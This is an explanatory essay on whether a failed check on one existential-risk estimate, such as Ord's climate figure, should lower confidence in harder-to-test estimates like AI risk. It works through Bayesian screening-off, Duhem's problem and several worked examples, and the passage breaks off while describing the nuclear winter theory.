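# Whether a failed check on one risk claim should lower confidence in related, harder-to-test risk claims

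## What does it mean to judge untested risk claims by tested ones?

A risk claim is a statement that some harm is possible, or has a certain probability, together with the argument behind it. People can check some risk claims by waiting to see whether a predicted event happens by a given date, running an experiment, or redoing a calculation. They mostly cannot check claims about human extinction in these ways, yet donors and governments still have to decide how seriously to take them. One possible guide is the record of the claims that people could check. If a claim about one danger turns out to overstate or understate the risk, that may or may not be a reason to doubt an untested claim about another danger. The question draws on probability theory and the philosophy of science, and it often comes up in arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which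 humanity never recovers.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, writes a blog critical of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. One series on the blog, "Exaggerating the risks", opens with climate change. When readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would come next, Thorstad gave two reasons for starting there: climate risks are among the easiest to study empirically, and a frequently cited estimate of them seemed much too high. Thorstad planned to draw some general lessons and then turn to engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, which worry effective altruists more and where evidence is harder to get. There is little dispute about the first reason. Beard and Kemp, in *Existential Change*, also count climate change among the risks that have had the most empirical study.

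### The two climate estimates

The frequently cited estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gives his best guesses of the risks over the next hundred years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through his table of estimates with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Ord puts the risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, AI that does not share human aims at 1 in 10, and the total for all risks at 1 in 6.

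Ord's 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from distrust of climate models and from the chance of a mechanism that nobody has thought of, not from a model's output. He had looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming, still found large habitable areas in them, and knew of no effect that could plausibly end humanity or civilisation. He compared this to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which researchers identified only in the early 1980s, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945.

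John Halstead worked through the known mechanisms instead, in a long report on climate change that was part of the research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead put recoverable fossil fuels at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, while some of the literature assumes 5 or 10. Burning all of it would most likely warm the planet by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. A runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the Earth is uninhabitable, would need a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, which that much fuel cannot produce. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time from any of them. For the indirect risk, chiefly that climate change helps to start a war between great powers, Halstead's best guess was also about 1 in 100,000, and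 Halstead found it hard to get an estimate above 1 in 1,000.

So the best guesses differ by a factor of about a hundred. *The Precipice* warns, in a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes, that the numbers in its table are there "to show the right order of magnitude", but a hundredfold gap is two orders of magnitude, which is more than that warning covers. Ord and Halstead were, however, measuring slightly different things. Halstead's figure for direct risk counts only extinction, while Ord's also counts permanent collapse, and the top of Halstead's range for indirect risk reaches Ord's estimate. Halstead is also reassured that life survived several periods when the Earth was upwards of 17°C hotter. Ord had hoped to use the same evidence but found it weaker than expected, because the continents were arranged differently then and because today's warming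 may be faster than any before it.

### The inference a reader might draw

Thorstad's forum comments state an order of work. They contain no formal argument that a bad climate estimate makes the AI estimates bad, and Thorstad had already put the risk from AI very low when reviewing a report on it by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, so that opinion did not depend on how the climate posts came out. Still, someone who watches the series take apart the climate figure and then move on to AI could easily reason like this:

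1. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change is much too high.
2. Climate change is among the risks with the most evidence, so estimates of it ought to be among the easiest to get right.
3. The same community, reasoning in much the same way, produced the high estimates for engineered pandemics and AI.
4. People who overestimate a risk when they have plenty of evidence will probably overestimate other risks when they have little.
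5. So the estimates for engineered pandemics and AI are probably too high as well.

The move from plenty of evidence to little is where I would expect most readers to nod, and it is the weakest part.

Thin evidence is a reason to expect larger errors, but those errors can go in either direction. The same person could overstate the danger from climate change and understate the danger from AI.

Thorstad did draw the inference in a later interview, *#18 David Thorstad*. Pierson and Gibert asked about what Thorstad calls "regression to the inscrutable", the habit of placing most of the risk where evidence is hardest to get. Thorstad replied that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war had all looked like threats to human survival, but that on examination none of them seemed likely to kill everyone. Thorstad concluded that estimates for the remaining risks should "go down pretty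 heavily, too".

Pierson objected that if we rule out the measurable risks, whatever worry remains naturally shifts to the hard-to-measure ones. Thorstad accepted that, but denied that much worry remains. Gibert's example of an author checking a book for errors illustrates the difference. Suppose the book has fifty sentences and the author finds the first forty-nine true. If the author knows for certain that one sentence is false, it must be the fiftieth. Otherwise, forty-nine true sentences are a good sign that the fiftieth is true as well. Thorstad thinks existential risk resembles the second case, since nobody has independent evidence that one of the listed catastrophes must happen this century. That seems right, but the inference depends on the sentences having something in common, such as one careful author. If a different stranger had written each sentence, the truth of the first forty-nine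 would be very little evidence for the fiftieth.

### Three kinds of check

It also matters in what sense Ord's climate estimate failed. The plainest way to check a claim is to compare it with what happened. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later, as Wiblin and colleagues recount, he was overseeing the first reactor. That failure suggested more danger.

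An experiment is a deliberate check on a claim. Before the first atomic explosion, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the heat might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans. They thought this was unlikely but worried about a gap in their calculations. Setting off the bomb tested the claim, which turned out to be false.

In the climate case, Halstead recalculated the risk and got a lower number than Ord's 1 in 1,000. Nothing that has happened to the climate has refuted Ord's estimate, and Halstead's figure is also a judgement that may need correcting. After Halstead's report came out, a reader found problems in its treatment of the "moist greenhouse", a less complete form of runaway warming. Halstead agreed to revise that part but still held that Ord's estimate was too high. Tracing known mechanisms one by one can show that each is unlikely to end humanity, but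 it is little help in estimating the risk from unknown mechanisms, which made up most of Ord's number. Halstead's work is a reason to lower the estimate, but how far depends on how much risk a person thinks it fair to allow for unknown mechanisms.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord later named two developments that reduce the existential risk from climate change, though without giving a new figure. The first is that emissions are heading for a lower path than the worst scenarios assumed, partly because people acted. This lowers the risk but doesn't show that the old estimate was wrong at the time. The second concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, as researchers learned that the extreme values had been less likely all along. Only the second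 development counts against the original estimate. In the forum discussion of the piece, one commenter pointed out that the IPCC had also come to expect more harm at a given temperature, and someone conceded in reply that "mixed" might be a better summary.

### Why some risk claims are hard to test

Human extinction can happen only once, so there are no past cases to count. The deadline on a typical estimate is decades away. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to record that the warning was right. The same was true of the earlier fear that the oceans would burn.

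Humanity's survival so far tests some risk claims. Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1%. Some philosophers discount this record because any species able to look back must have survived. The argument does not apply to engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because humanity has not lived with either for 2,000 centuries.

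Small probabilities bring a further difficulty, and explaining it requires three terms. A *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing some evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Wiblin's example is an ordinary die that has landed out of sight. The prior that it shows a two is 1/6. Then someone who can see it mentions that the number is even, and the posterior is 1/3. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability of an even number is 1 if the die shows a two and 2/5 if it doesn't, because two of the other five faces are even. The ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 2/5, or 2.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 5 by 2.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 1/3.

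Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true climate risk this century is Ord's 1 in 1,000 or a Halstead-like 1 in 100,000, and the century then ends without a catastrophe. That outcome had a probability of 0.999 on the higher figure and 0.99999 on the lower one. The likelihood ratio is about 0.999, so confidence in the higher figure falls only from 50% to 49.975%. Even an estimate as high as 1 in 10, set against a rival of 1 in 1,000, would drop only from 50% to about 47%. A safe outcome can refute a confident prediction of catastrophe, but it is very weak evidence against a modest probability of one, so recalculating the estimate is often the only check available.

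### What might connect a tested claim to an untested one

A failed check on a climate risk claim should lower confidence in an AI risk claim only if something connects the two, and anyone who argues that it should has to show that connection rather than assume it. There are four possible connections.

The two claims may share an assumption, but Ord's climate and AI figures are built differently. His climate figure relies on the idea that an unprecedented change to the planet deserves some allowance for unknown mechanisms. He gets the AI figure of 10% by multiplying about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Someone could decide that the climate allowance was far too generous without changing either of the AI probabilities.

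A shared method is a more plausible reason for a failed check on one estimate to lower confidence in the others. Ord presents the table as personal judgement, separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. If his way of turning a body of reading into a probability tends to give numbers that are too high, every row could be too high.

The claims may instead share an author, in which case a failed check casts doubt on that person's judgement. That doubt applies to other people's views only as far as they rely on that person, and Ord is not the only one worried about AI. Halstead, whose recalculation lowered the climate figure, still considers the risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war much higher than most people recognise.

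Last, the claims may merely resemble each other, as two warnings of catastrophe do. Thorstad's comparison with the boy who cried wolf, in the interview with Pierson and Gibert, relies heavily on this kind of resemblance, though the warnings in the fable also all come from the same boy.

Risk estimates can stay high where evidence is thin without anyone having made a mistake. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) imagines a person who hears of several possible dangers and reasonably gives each about a 10% chance of causing an existential disaster by default. For each danger, there is about a 90% chance that a much clearer view would make the person less worried. Climate change allows a clearer view because there are models with some proven accuracy and a record of past temperature changes. For AI, Garfinkel argues, people had to rely on loose analogies,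 abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that would probably differ a great deal from later ones. The person therefore becomes less worried about climate change but still gives AI a chance near 10%, even while expecting that a clear view of AI would probably be reassuring too.

Garfinkel judges each danger on its own evidence, so finding that climate change doesn't pose the claimed danger doesn't change the estimate for AI. Thorstad treats such a finding as evidence about the remaining dangers too. Garfinkel is right if the claims have nothing relevant in common, but if the same habit of overestimation produced them all, the 10% estimate was too high from the start.

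## How can evidence against one claim count against another?

Suppose two risk claims rest on the same premise, and one of them fails a check. If one condition holds, we can calculate how far confidence in the other should drop using a single multiplication.

### The product formula

A is the tested claim, B is the untested claim, and E is the result of the check. A and B both depend on an assumption, S, which is either true or false. P(B) is the probability of B before the check (the prior), and P(B|E), "the probability of B given E", is its probability once the result is known (the posterior).

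The condition is that S *screens off* E from B. This means that for someone who already knows whether S is true, the result of the check gives no further information about B:

P(B|S and E) = P(B|S), and P(B|not S and E) = P(B|not S)

The derivation is short. Before the check, the probability of B is an average of its probability with S and its probability without S, weighted by how likely S is:

P(B) = P(B|S) × P(S) + P(B|not S) × [1 − P(S)]

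After the check, the weights change. Because S screens off E from B, nothing else does:

P(B|E) = P(B|S) × P(S|E) + P(B|not S) × [1 − P(S|E)]

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the product formula:

P(B|E) − P(B) = [P(B|S) − P(B|not S)] × [P(S|E) − P(S)]

The first bracket, the *dependence* of B on S, is how much more probable B is if S is true than if S is false. The second, the *shift* in S, is how much the check changed confidence in that shared assumption.

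If B does not depend on S, B is equally likely whether or not S is true, so a failed check on S should not change confidence in B, however much it lowers confidence in S. For example, Ord's estimate of AI risk is independent of his allowance for unknown climate mechanisms.

If the shift is zero, the result was equally likely whether or not S was true. A may have failed the check, but the check didn't test S, so confidence in B again stays the same. A quiet century comes very close to this, because it barely lowers confidence that the climate risk is 1 in 1,000. Even a claim that must be true if that figure is right, and false if it is wrong, would lose only 0.025 percentage points of confidence.

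### A dormant volcano

In an invented example, geologists suspect that magma is rising under a dormant volcano and give this assumption, S, a probability of 0.5. Claim A is that the ground above will bulge measurably this year. It has a probability of 0.8 if magma is rising and 0.2 if not, because rising magma doesn't always cause a measurable bulge and other things can cause one. Claim B is that the volcano will have a huge eruption within the next thousand years, a period too long for anyone alive today to observe in full. It has a probability of 0.4 if magma is rising and 0.05 if not. The prior probability of B is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.225.

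The year passes without a bulge. The probability of that was 0.2 if magma was rising and 0.8 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. The odds on S fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 4, which lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.2, a change of −0.3. The probability of B is 0.4 if S is true and 0.05 if it is false, a difference of 0.35. Multiplying 0.35 by −0.3 gives −0.105, so the probability of B falls from 0.225 to 0.12.

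So the geologists nearly halve their estimate of the eruption risk without having observed anything about eruptions. They shouldn't go much lower, though. Even if they ruled out rising magma completely, B would still have a probability of 0.05, because eruptions can have other causes. If the instrument might have been broken, the probability of S would shift less.

The effect also shrinks as the chain of reasoning gets longer. *Screening off generalized* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2021) gives a version of the formula that compares the two possible results of a check. In the volcano case, S has a probability of 0.8 after a bulge and 0.2 without one, a difference of 0.6. Multiplying this by the dependence of 0.35 gives 0.21, the gap between B's probability after a bulge (0.33) and without one (0.12). Each further link multiplies the gap by another number, usually well below 1.

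Someone might reason from a bad climate estimate to Ord's general habits, from his habits to those of a whole community, and from those to another person's estimate of AI risk. If each link has a strength of 0.6, the whole chain has a strength of about 0.22. Roche (2015), in *Evidential Support, Transitivity, and Screening-Off*, makes the related point that if "support" means substantial support, two supporting links do not guarantee that the first claim supports the last, even with screening off.

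### Why correlation is not enough

S is needed because evidence against A may not be evidence against B, even when A and B tend to be true together. A hypothetical earthquake fault shows this.

Claim A is that the fault will produce small tremors soon, and claim B is that it will produce a large quake later. An active fault is likely to do both and an inactive fault is likely to do neither, so the claims are usually both true or both false. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and learning that one is true would raise the probability of the other to 0.8.

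Seismologists then record months of silence on a stretch of the fault where small tremors used to be common. One explanation is that the two sides of the fault have locked, so the strain that small tremors would have released is building up and the fault may later release it all at once. Suppose silence has a probability of 0.9 if a large quake will come without small tremors first, and 0.1 in every other case.

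| What the fault will do | Prior | Probability of silence | Prior × probability of silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tremors and a large quake | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Small tremors only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| A large quake only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.18, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posteriors. The probability of "small tremors soon" falls from 0.5 to 0.28, while that of "a large quake later" rises from 0.5 to 0.72. Anyone relying on the correlation would have wrongly lowered their estimate of a large quake.

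The two claims were correlated. Someone who learned only that there would be no small tremors, and not how anyone had found out, should lower the probability of a large quake from 0.5 to 0.2. But people hardly ever learn only that a claim is false. They learn the result of a particular check, and here the result was also a sign that the fault had locked. Knowing that the fault is active, which seems the obvious assumption shared by both claims, does not make the silence irrelevant to the large quake, because silence is more worrying on an active fault than on a dead one.

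The product formula works again with a better choice of S. Let S be "the fault is locked", which we treat as equivalent to a large quake coming without small tremors. The silence raises the probability of S from 0.1 to 0.5, a shift of 0.4. A large quake is certain if the fault is locked and has a probability of 4/9 if it isn't, so the dependence is 5/9 and the probability of a large quake rises by about 0.22. Small tremors are impossible if the fault is locked and have a probability of 5/9 if it isn't, so their dependence is −5/9 and their probability falls by the same amount. Evidence for the shared assumption therefore supports one claim and counts against the other.

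Rivalry between claims can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a company whose revenue went up. This is some evidence that every company in its sector grew, but it may also be evidence against growth at a particular competitor, if the first company took that competitor's customers. Pierson's objection to Thorstad requires a similar rivalry, in which the total danger is roughly fixed, so that less in one place means more in another.

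### Going up to a theory and down again

A cleverer shortcut goes through a general theory. Each step sounds reasonable, but the same steps would connect any two claims. On this reasoning, the fact that Ord's climate figure is too high supports the theory that his climate and AI figures are both too high. Since that theory implies that the AI figure is too high, the failure of the climate figure would support that as well.

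*Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, by the philosopher Carl Hempel (1945), holds that evidence which confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it, because a consequence only repeats some or all of what the hypothesis already asserts. This is his *special consequence condition*. He rejected the converse rule, that evidence which confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that implies it, because the two rules together lead to absurdity. For example, observing a raven confirms "this is a raven". Under the converse rule, it would also confirm "this is a raven and Hooke's law is true", where Hooke's law says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Under the special consequence condition, it would then confirm Hooke's law.

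Rudolf Carnap, another philosopher of science, objected to the downward step instead. Salmon (1975) explains in *Confirmation and Relevance* that Carnap noticed "confirm" can mean either that the evidence leaves a hypothesis highly probable or that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. The special consequence condition holds on the first meaning, because a consequence can never be less probable than the hypothesis that implies it, but fails on the second.

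Earman and Salmon (1992), in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, give a counterexample that goes back to Carnap. Ten people with equal chances of winning play in a chess tournament:

| | Locals | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Suppose we learn that a woman has won. Three of the five women are from out of town, so the probability that an out-of-towner won rises from 1/2 to 3/5. That claim entails the weaker claim that the winner is either an out-of-towner or a senior, yet the probability of the weaker claim falls from 7/10 to 3/5. The weaker claim is false only if a local junior won, and local juniors make up three of the ten players but two of the five women.

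Hempel broadly accepted Carnap's approach in 1964, according to Salmon. Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, defends the original conditions by arguing that Hempel meant the first kind of confirmation. Huber may well be right about Hempel, but that doesn't justify the shortcut. Whether a failed check should *lower* confidence is a question about change, so the second kind is the relevant one.

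Evidence can support a claim while making something that claim implies slightly less probable. Roche and Shogenji (2014), in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, discuss a zoo visitor who sees what looks like a zebra. The sight supports "this is a zebra", which implies "this is not a mule in disguise". But a well-disguised mule would look the same. If the visitor first gave a disguised mule a 1% chance, a zebra 90% and some animal that looks quite different 9%, the sight raises the chance of a disguised mule to about 1.1%. "This is not a mule in disguise" remains very probable, but its probability falls from 99% to about 98.9%.

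For Ord's figures, the downward step fails in a simpler way. Suppose someone gives each figure a 50% chance of being too high and treats the two as independent, so "both are too high" gets 25%. Halstead's recalculation then convinces this person that the climate figure is too high. "Both are too high" rises to 50%, because the climate part is now certain, but the chance that the AI figure is too high stays at 50%. To raise that chance, a critic needs something that could have produced both errors, such as a habit of overestimating risks, which can then serve as S.

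### When support carries over

If one claim supports a second and the second supports a third, the first need not support the third. *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (Roche, 2012) shows this with a pack of cards. Learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be red, and learning that a card is red makes it more likely to be a diamond, but a heart is never a diamond. The colour does not screen off the suit, because learning that a red card is a heart still changes the probability that it is a diamond.

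Shogenji (2003) proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* that support carries over from the first claim to the third when the middle claim screens off the first from the third. Roche's version of the proof ends in an equivalent form of the product formula, which replaces the dependence with (P(B|S) − P(B)) ÷ (1 − P(S)). In the volcano case, this is 0.175 ÷ 0.5 = 0.35, the same value as before.

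Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober published a similar proof about causes in 1983. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suspect the idea is older. Hans Reichenbach, who coined the term "screening off" in a book published after his death in 1953, had already worked out the mathematics for two events with a common cause. Two claims that share an assumption have the same structure.

Shogenji thought that exact screening off usually holds for testimony, since a person who knows whether a statement is true has no more use for the fact that somebody made it. Roche discusses two exceptions. If the Dalai Lama says in Hindi that he lives in India, this is evidence that he speaks Hindi even for someone who already knows where he lives. If a reliable daughter reports that the neighbour has bought a Ferrari, her report is good evidence that the neighbour has bought a sports car, even if she got the make wrong.

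The Ferrari example has a counterpart in risk claims. Suppose an engineer predicts that a river will rise three metres and flood a town, but it rises 2.9 metres and stops just below the top of the town's flood wall. The prediction failed, but hardly anyone would feel safer about next year, because a near miss is itself evidence of danger.

Exact screening off isn't needed to tell which way confidence in B should move, because Roche proved that support carries over under a weaker condition. Applied to failed checks, the reasoning is as follows. Suppose that the failure makes S less likely, and that B is more likely if S is true than if it is false. Then the failure must also make B less likely, provided that it would not raise the probability of B for someone who already knew whether S was true.

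The volcano example would pass this test even if screening off failed in a realistic way. If magma is rising but the ground doesn't bulge, there may not be much magma, which is a further reason to expect no huge eruption. The probability of B would then fall by more than the product formula predicts. The fault example fails the test if S is "the fault is active", because the silence directly raises the probability of B.

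Atkinson and Peijnenburg relax the condition further. For example, a direct effect may push the wrong way if S is true, as long as a large enough effect pushes the right way if S is false. They also show that once there are direct effects, support no longer has to weaken along the chain. Their example is haemophilia among Queen Victoria's descendants. Her son Leopold had the disease, and so did Rupert, the son of Leopold's daughter Alice. If Alice was a carrier, with the gene but not the disease, Rupert's chance of having it was one half. But someone who knows only that Leopold had the disease must allow for the possibility that Alice had it too, in which case Rupert was certain to have it. Rupert's chance is therefore higher given that his grandfather had the disease than given that his mother was a carrier.

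A critic of risk estimates therefore has to name the shared assumption and also ask whether anything else the failed check revealed makes the untested danger more likely.

### If failure lowers confidence, success must raise it

Before a check takes place, the probability of B is an average over the two results that the check might have:

P(B) = P(fail) × P(B|fail) + P(pass) × P(B|pass)

The prior probability of B is the average of its probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would lower the probability of B, a pass must raise it. In the volcano case, a missing bulge lowers the probability of an eruption from 0.225 to 0.12, and a bulge raises it to 0.33.

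The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist treats a child's report of abuse as evidence that the father is guilty, but also treats the absence of a report as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence has frightened the child into silence. Either reading could be defensible alone, but the same person can't hold both, because then the father's guilt would become more probable whether or not the child reported abuse.

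Readers of Thorstad's series can use the same rule to test themselves. Suppose Halstead had recalculated the climate risk and got 1 in 100, ten times higher than Ord's figure. Readers who would have said that AI has nothing to do with the climate, and left their estimate of the risk from AI unchanged, can't use his actual, lower figure as a reason to worry less about AI.

Failing a check can lower confidence by a different amount than passing would raise it. The fall multiplied by the probability of failing equals the rise multiplied by the probability of passing, so the less expected result has the larger effect. Suppose instead that a bulge is likely either way, with a probability of 0.96 if magma is rising and 0.84 if not. A missing bulge still lowers the probability of an eruption from 0.225 to 0.12, but a bulge raises it only to about 0.237. If a bulge is unlikely either way, with probabilities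 of 0.16 and 0.04, its presence raises the probability of an eruption to 0.33, while its absence lowers it only to about 0.213.

Thorstad started with an estimate that already looked much too high. Readers who shared that impression expected the estimate to fail, so its failure should have changed their minds about other risks only a little. They would have learned more if it had held up.

Garfinkel imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at 10% but is 90% sure that a clearer view would be reassuring. This person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might reach, weighted by how likely each one is. If the reassuring view would lower the figure to 1%, the other view has to raise it to 91%, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%. Someone who expects to be reassured and can't imagine any result that would raise the figure anywhere near 91% should already put the risk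 below 10%.

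## When a prediction fails, which of its assumptions is to blame?

In the volcano example, the missing bulge counted against one assumption, that magma was rising. Real predictions usually depend on several assumptions, so when a prediction fails, we have to work out which assumption was wrong before deciding what else to doubt. The failure weakens the untested claim only if that claim also depends on the wrong assumption.

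### Duhem's problem

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis on its own (*Physical Theory and Experiment*, 1954, an extract from the English translation of his book). To get a prediction from it, the physicist has to add *auxiliary assumptions*, including the theories that explain how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

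One of Duhem's examples is the speed of light in water. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles. This theory, together with some assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, seems to have thought that such a result would conclusively disprove the projectile theory. Duhem argued that the mistake might lie in the assumptions about attraction and repulsion, and that physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory that fit Foucault's result.

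That can sound like an excuse for never giving up a theory, and sometimes it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

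Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker has an easier job because he can take a watch apart and examine each wheel separately. With some failed predictions, including the one about the oil fires discussed below, we can examine the assumptions separately to a greater extent than Duhem allowed.

### How the blame divides

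Suppose a prediction comes true if two independent assumptions, S and H, both hold, and fails otherwise. S is a core assumption that the untested claim also needs, and its probability before the test is 0.7. H is an auxiliary assumption that matters only to the tested claim. The table compares a case in which H has a probability of 0.5 before the test with one in which it has a probability of 0.9.

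| Which premises are true | Prior, H at 0.5 | After the failure | Prior, H at 0.9 | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and H | 0.35 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| S only | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| H only | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The failure rules out the top row. Dividing each remaining prior by their total, which is 0.65 if H started at 0.5 and 0.37 if H started at 0.9, gives the new probabilities. In the first case, S falls from 0.7 to 0.54 and H falls from 0.5 to 0.23. In the second, S falls from 0.7 to 0.19, while H falls only from 0.9 to 0.73.

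A failed prediction is strong evidence against a core assumption only if the auxiliary assumptions were well supported. In forecasts about unprecedented events, they seldom are. Four independent auxiliary assumptions with a probability of 0.84 each have a joint probability of about 0.5, so they protect the core assumption from blame as much as a single auxiliary assumption with a probability of 0.5 would.

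If separate evidence shows that H was false, the probability of S returns to 0.7, because the prediction would then have failed whether or not S was true. If the evidence shows that H was true, S must be false. Checking the auxiliary assumptions can therefore be more useful than arguing about how plausible they were beforehand.

### Newton's theory and the moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this kind of arithmetic to a real episode in 1979. Pierre-Simon Laplace had used Newton's theory to calculate how quickly the moon's motion should appear to speed up, and his answer matched the observations. Astronomers saw this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected answer did not match. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's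 rotation were too small to matter. (If the Earth's rotation slows, the moon appears to speed up.)

In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) defends this apparent double standard as rational. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption a prior of 0.6. He then asks how probable the moon's observed motion was in each case, on a scale where 1 means some unknown influence on the Earth's rotation could easily account for it.

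| | Prior | Relative probability of the observed motion | Prior × relative probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, other influences negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, other influences matter | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| Newton wrong, other influences negligible | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| Newton wrong, other influences matter | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

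The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. This difference is mostly due to the 0.02 in the third row. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how seriously astronomers took them, could have explained the moon's acceleration by themselves, so rejecting Newton's theory would have done almost nothing to explain it.

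Dorling shows that a failed prediction can count mostly against the more probable premise. If Newton's theory starts at only 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the auxiliary to 0.067. The same can happen with S and H when H starts at 0.9. If only 2% of the alternatives to S could have produced the observed result with H true, S falls from 0.7 to 0.66 instead of 0.19, and H ends at 0.05.

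A theory loses this protection when rival theories easily explain the result. Dorling's example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory would have predicted, so the failure badly damaged Marx's theory.

Michael Strevens proposed a simpler treatment in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He isolated the effect of learning merely that the core and the auxiliary cannot both be true. For independent premises, the new probability of S is then

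P(S) × [1 − P(H)] ÷ [1 − P(S) × P(H)]

which gives the 0.54 and 0.19 of the earlier example. An attraction of this formula is that nobody has to estimate how well the rivals to S would have explained the result. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the simplification is much stronger than it looks. The formula is exact only if the observed result was just as probable with S true and H false as it was with S false. In the moon example, those relative probabilities are 1 and about 0.41, and Strevens's formula would put Newton's theory at 0.78 rather than 0.897. Fitelson and Waterman have the better of this for risk claims, because scientists nearly always know more than that a forecast failed. They know what happened instead.

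The philosopher Deborah Mayo raises a deeper objection in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996). She calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem, in which someone starts from the verdict scientists reached and looks for probabilities that produce it. If the labels on the two premises were swapped, the same arithmetic would put the blame on Newton's theory. Mayo also distinguishes having positive evidence that an auxiliary assumption is false from merely being unable to rule that out. On her view, the moon's motion alone meant only that astronomers could not yet blame Newton's theory, and it gave them no grounds for a figure as low as 0.003.

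Dorling can answer part of this, since his conclusion holds even when the priors change a lot. But someone still has to justify the 2%, and Mayo is right that arithmetic can't do that. She advises testing the suspect premises one at a time. Astronomers could do little of this with the moon, but researchers in Kuwait could test premises about the smoke by flying through it.

### The nuclear winter theory

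Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in 1982 that a nuclear war would start huge forest fires and darken the sky. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that burning cities would produce more soot than burning forests, and that the climate could change drastically.

In their theory, nuclear explosions set cities alight, and the fires create updrafts that carry smoke into the air. Some of the soot sticks to water droplets and falls as rain, but the researchers expected 75 to 90 percent of the smoke to stay in the air, because they assumed that oily particles repel water. Sunlight heats the black smoke, which warms the air around it, and the warm air lifts the smoke higher, a process they called *self-lofting*. At 8 to 10 miles (13 to 16 km), the smoke enters the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it stays for months and spreads around the planet. The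 interiors of continents cool by as much as 70°F (39°C) and harvests fail, possibly killing far more people than the explosions do.

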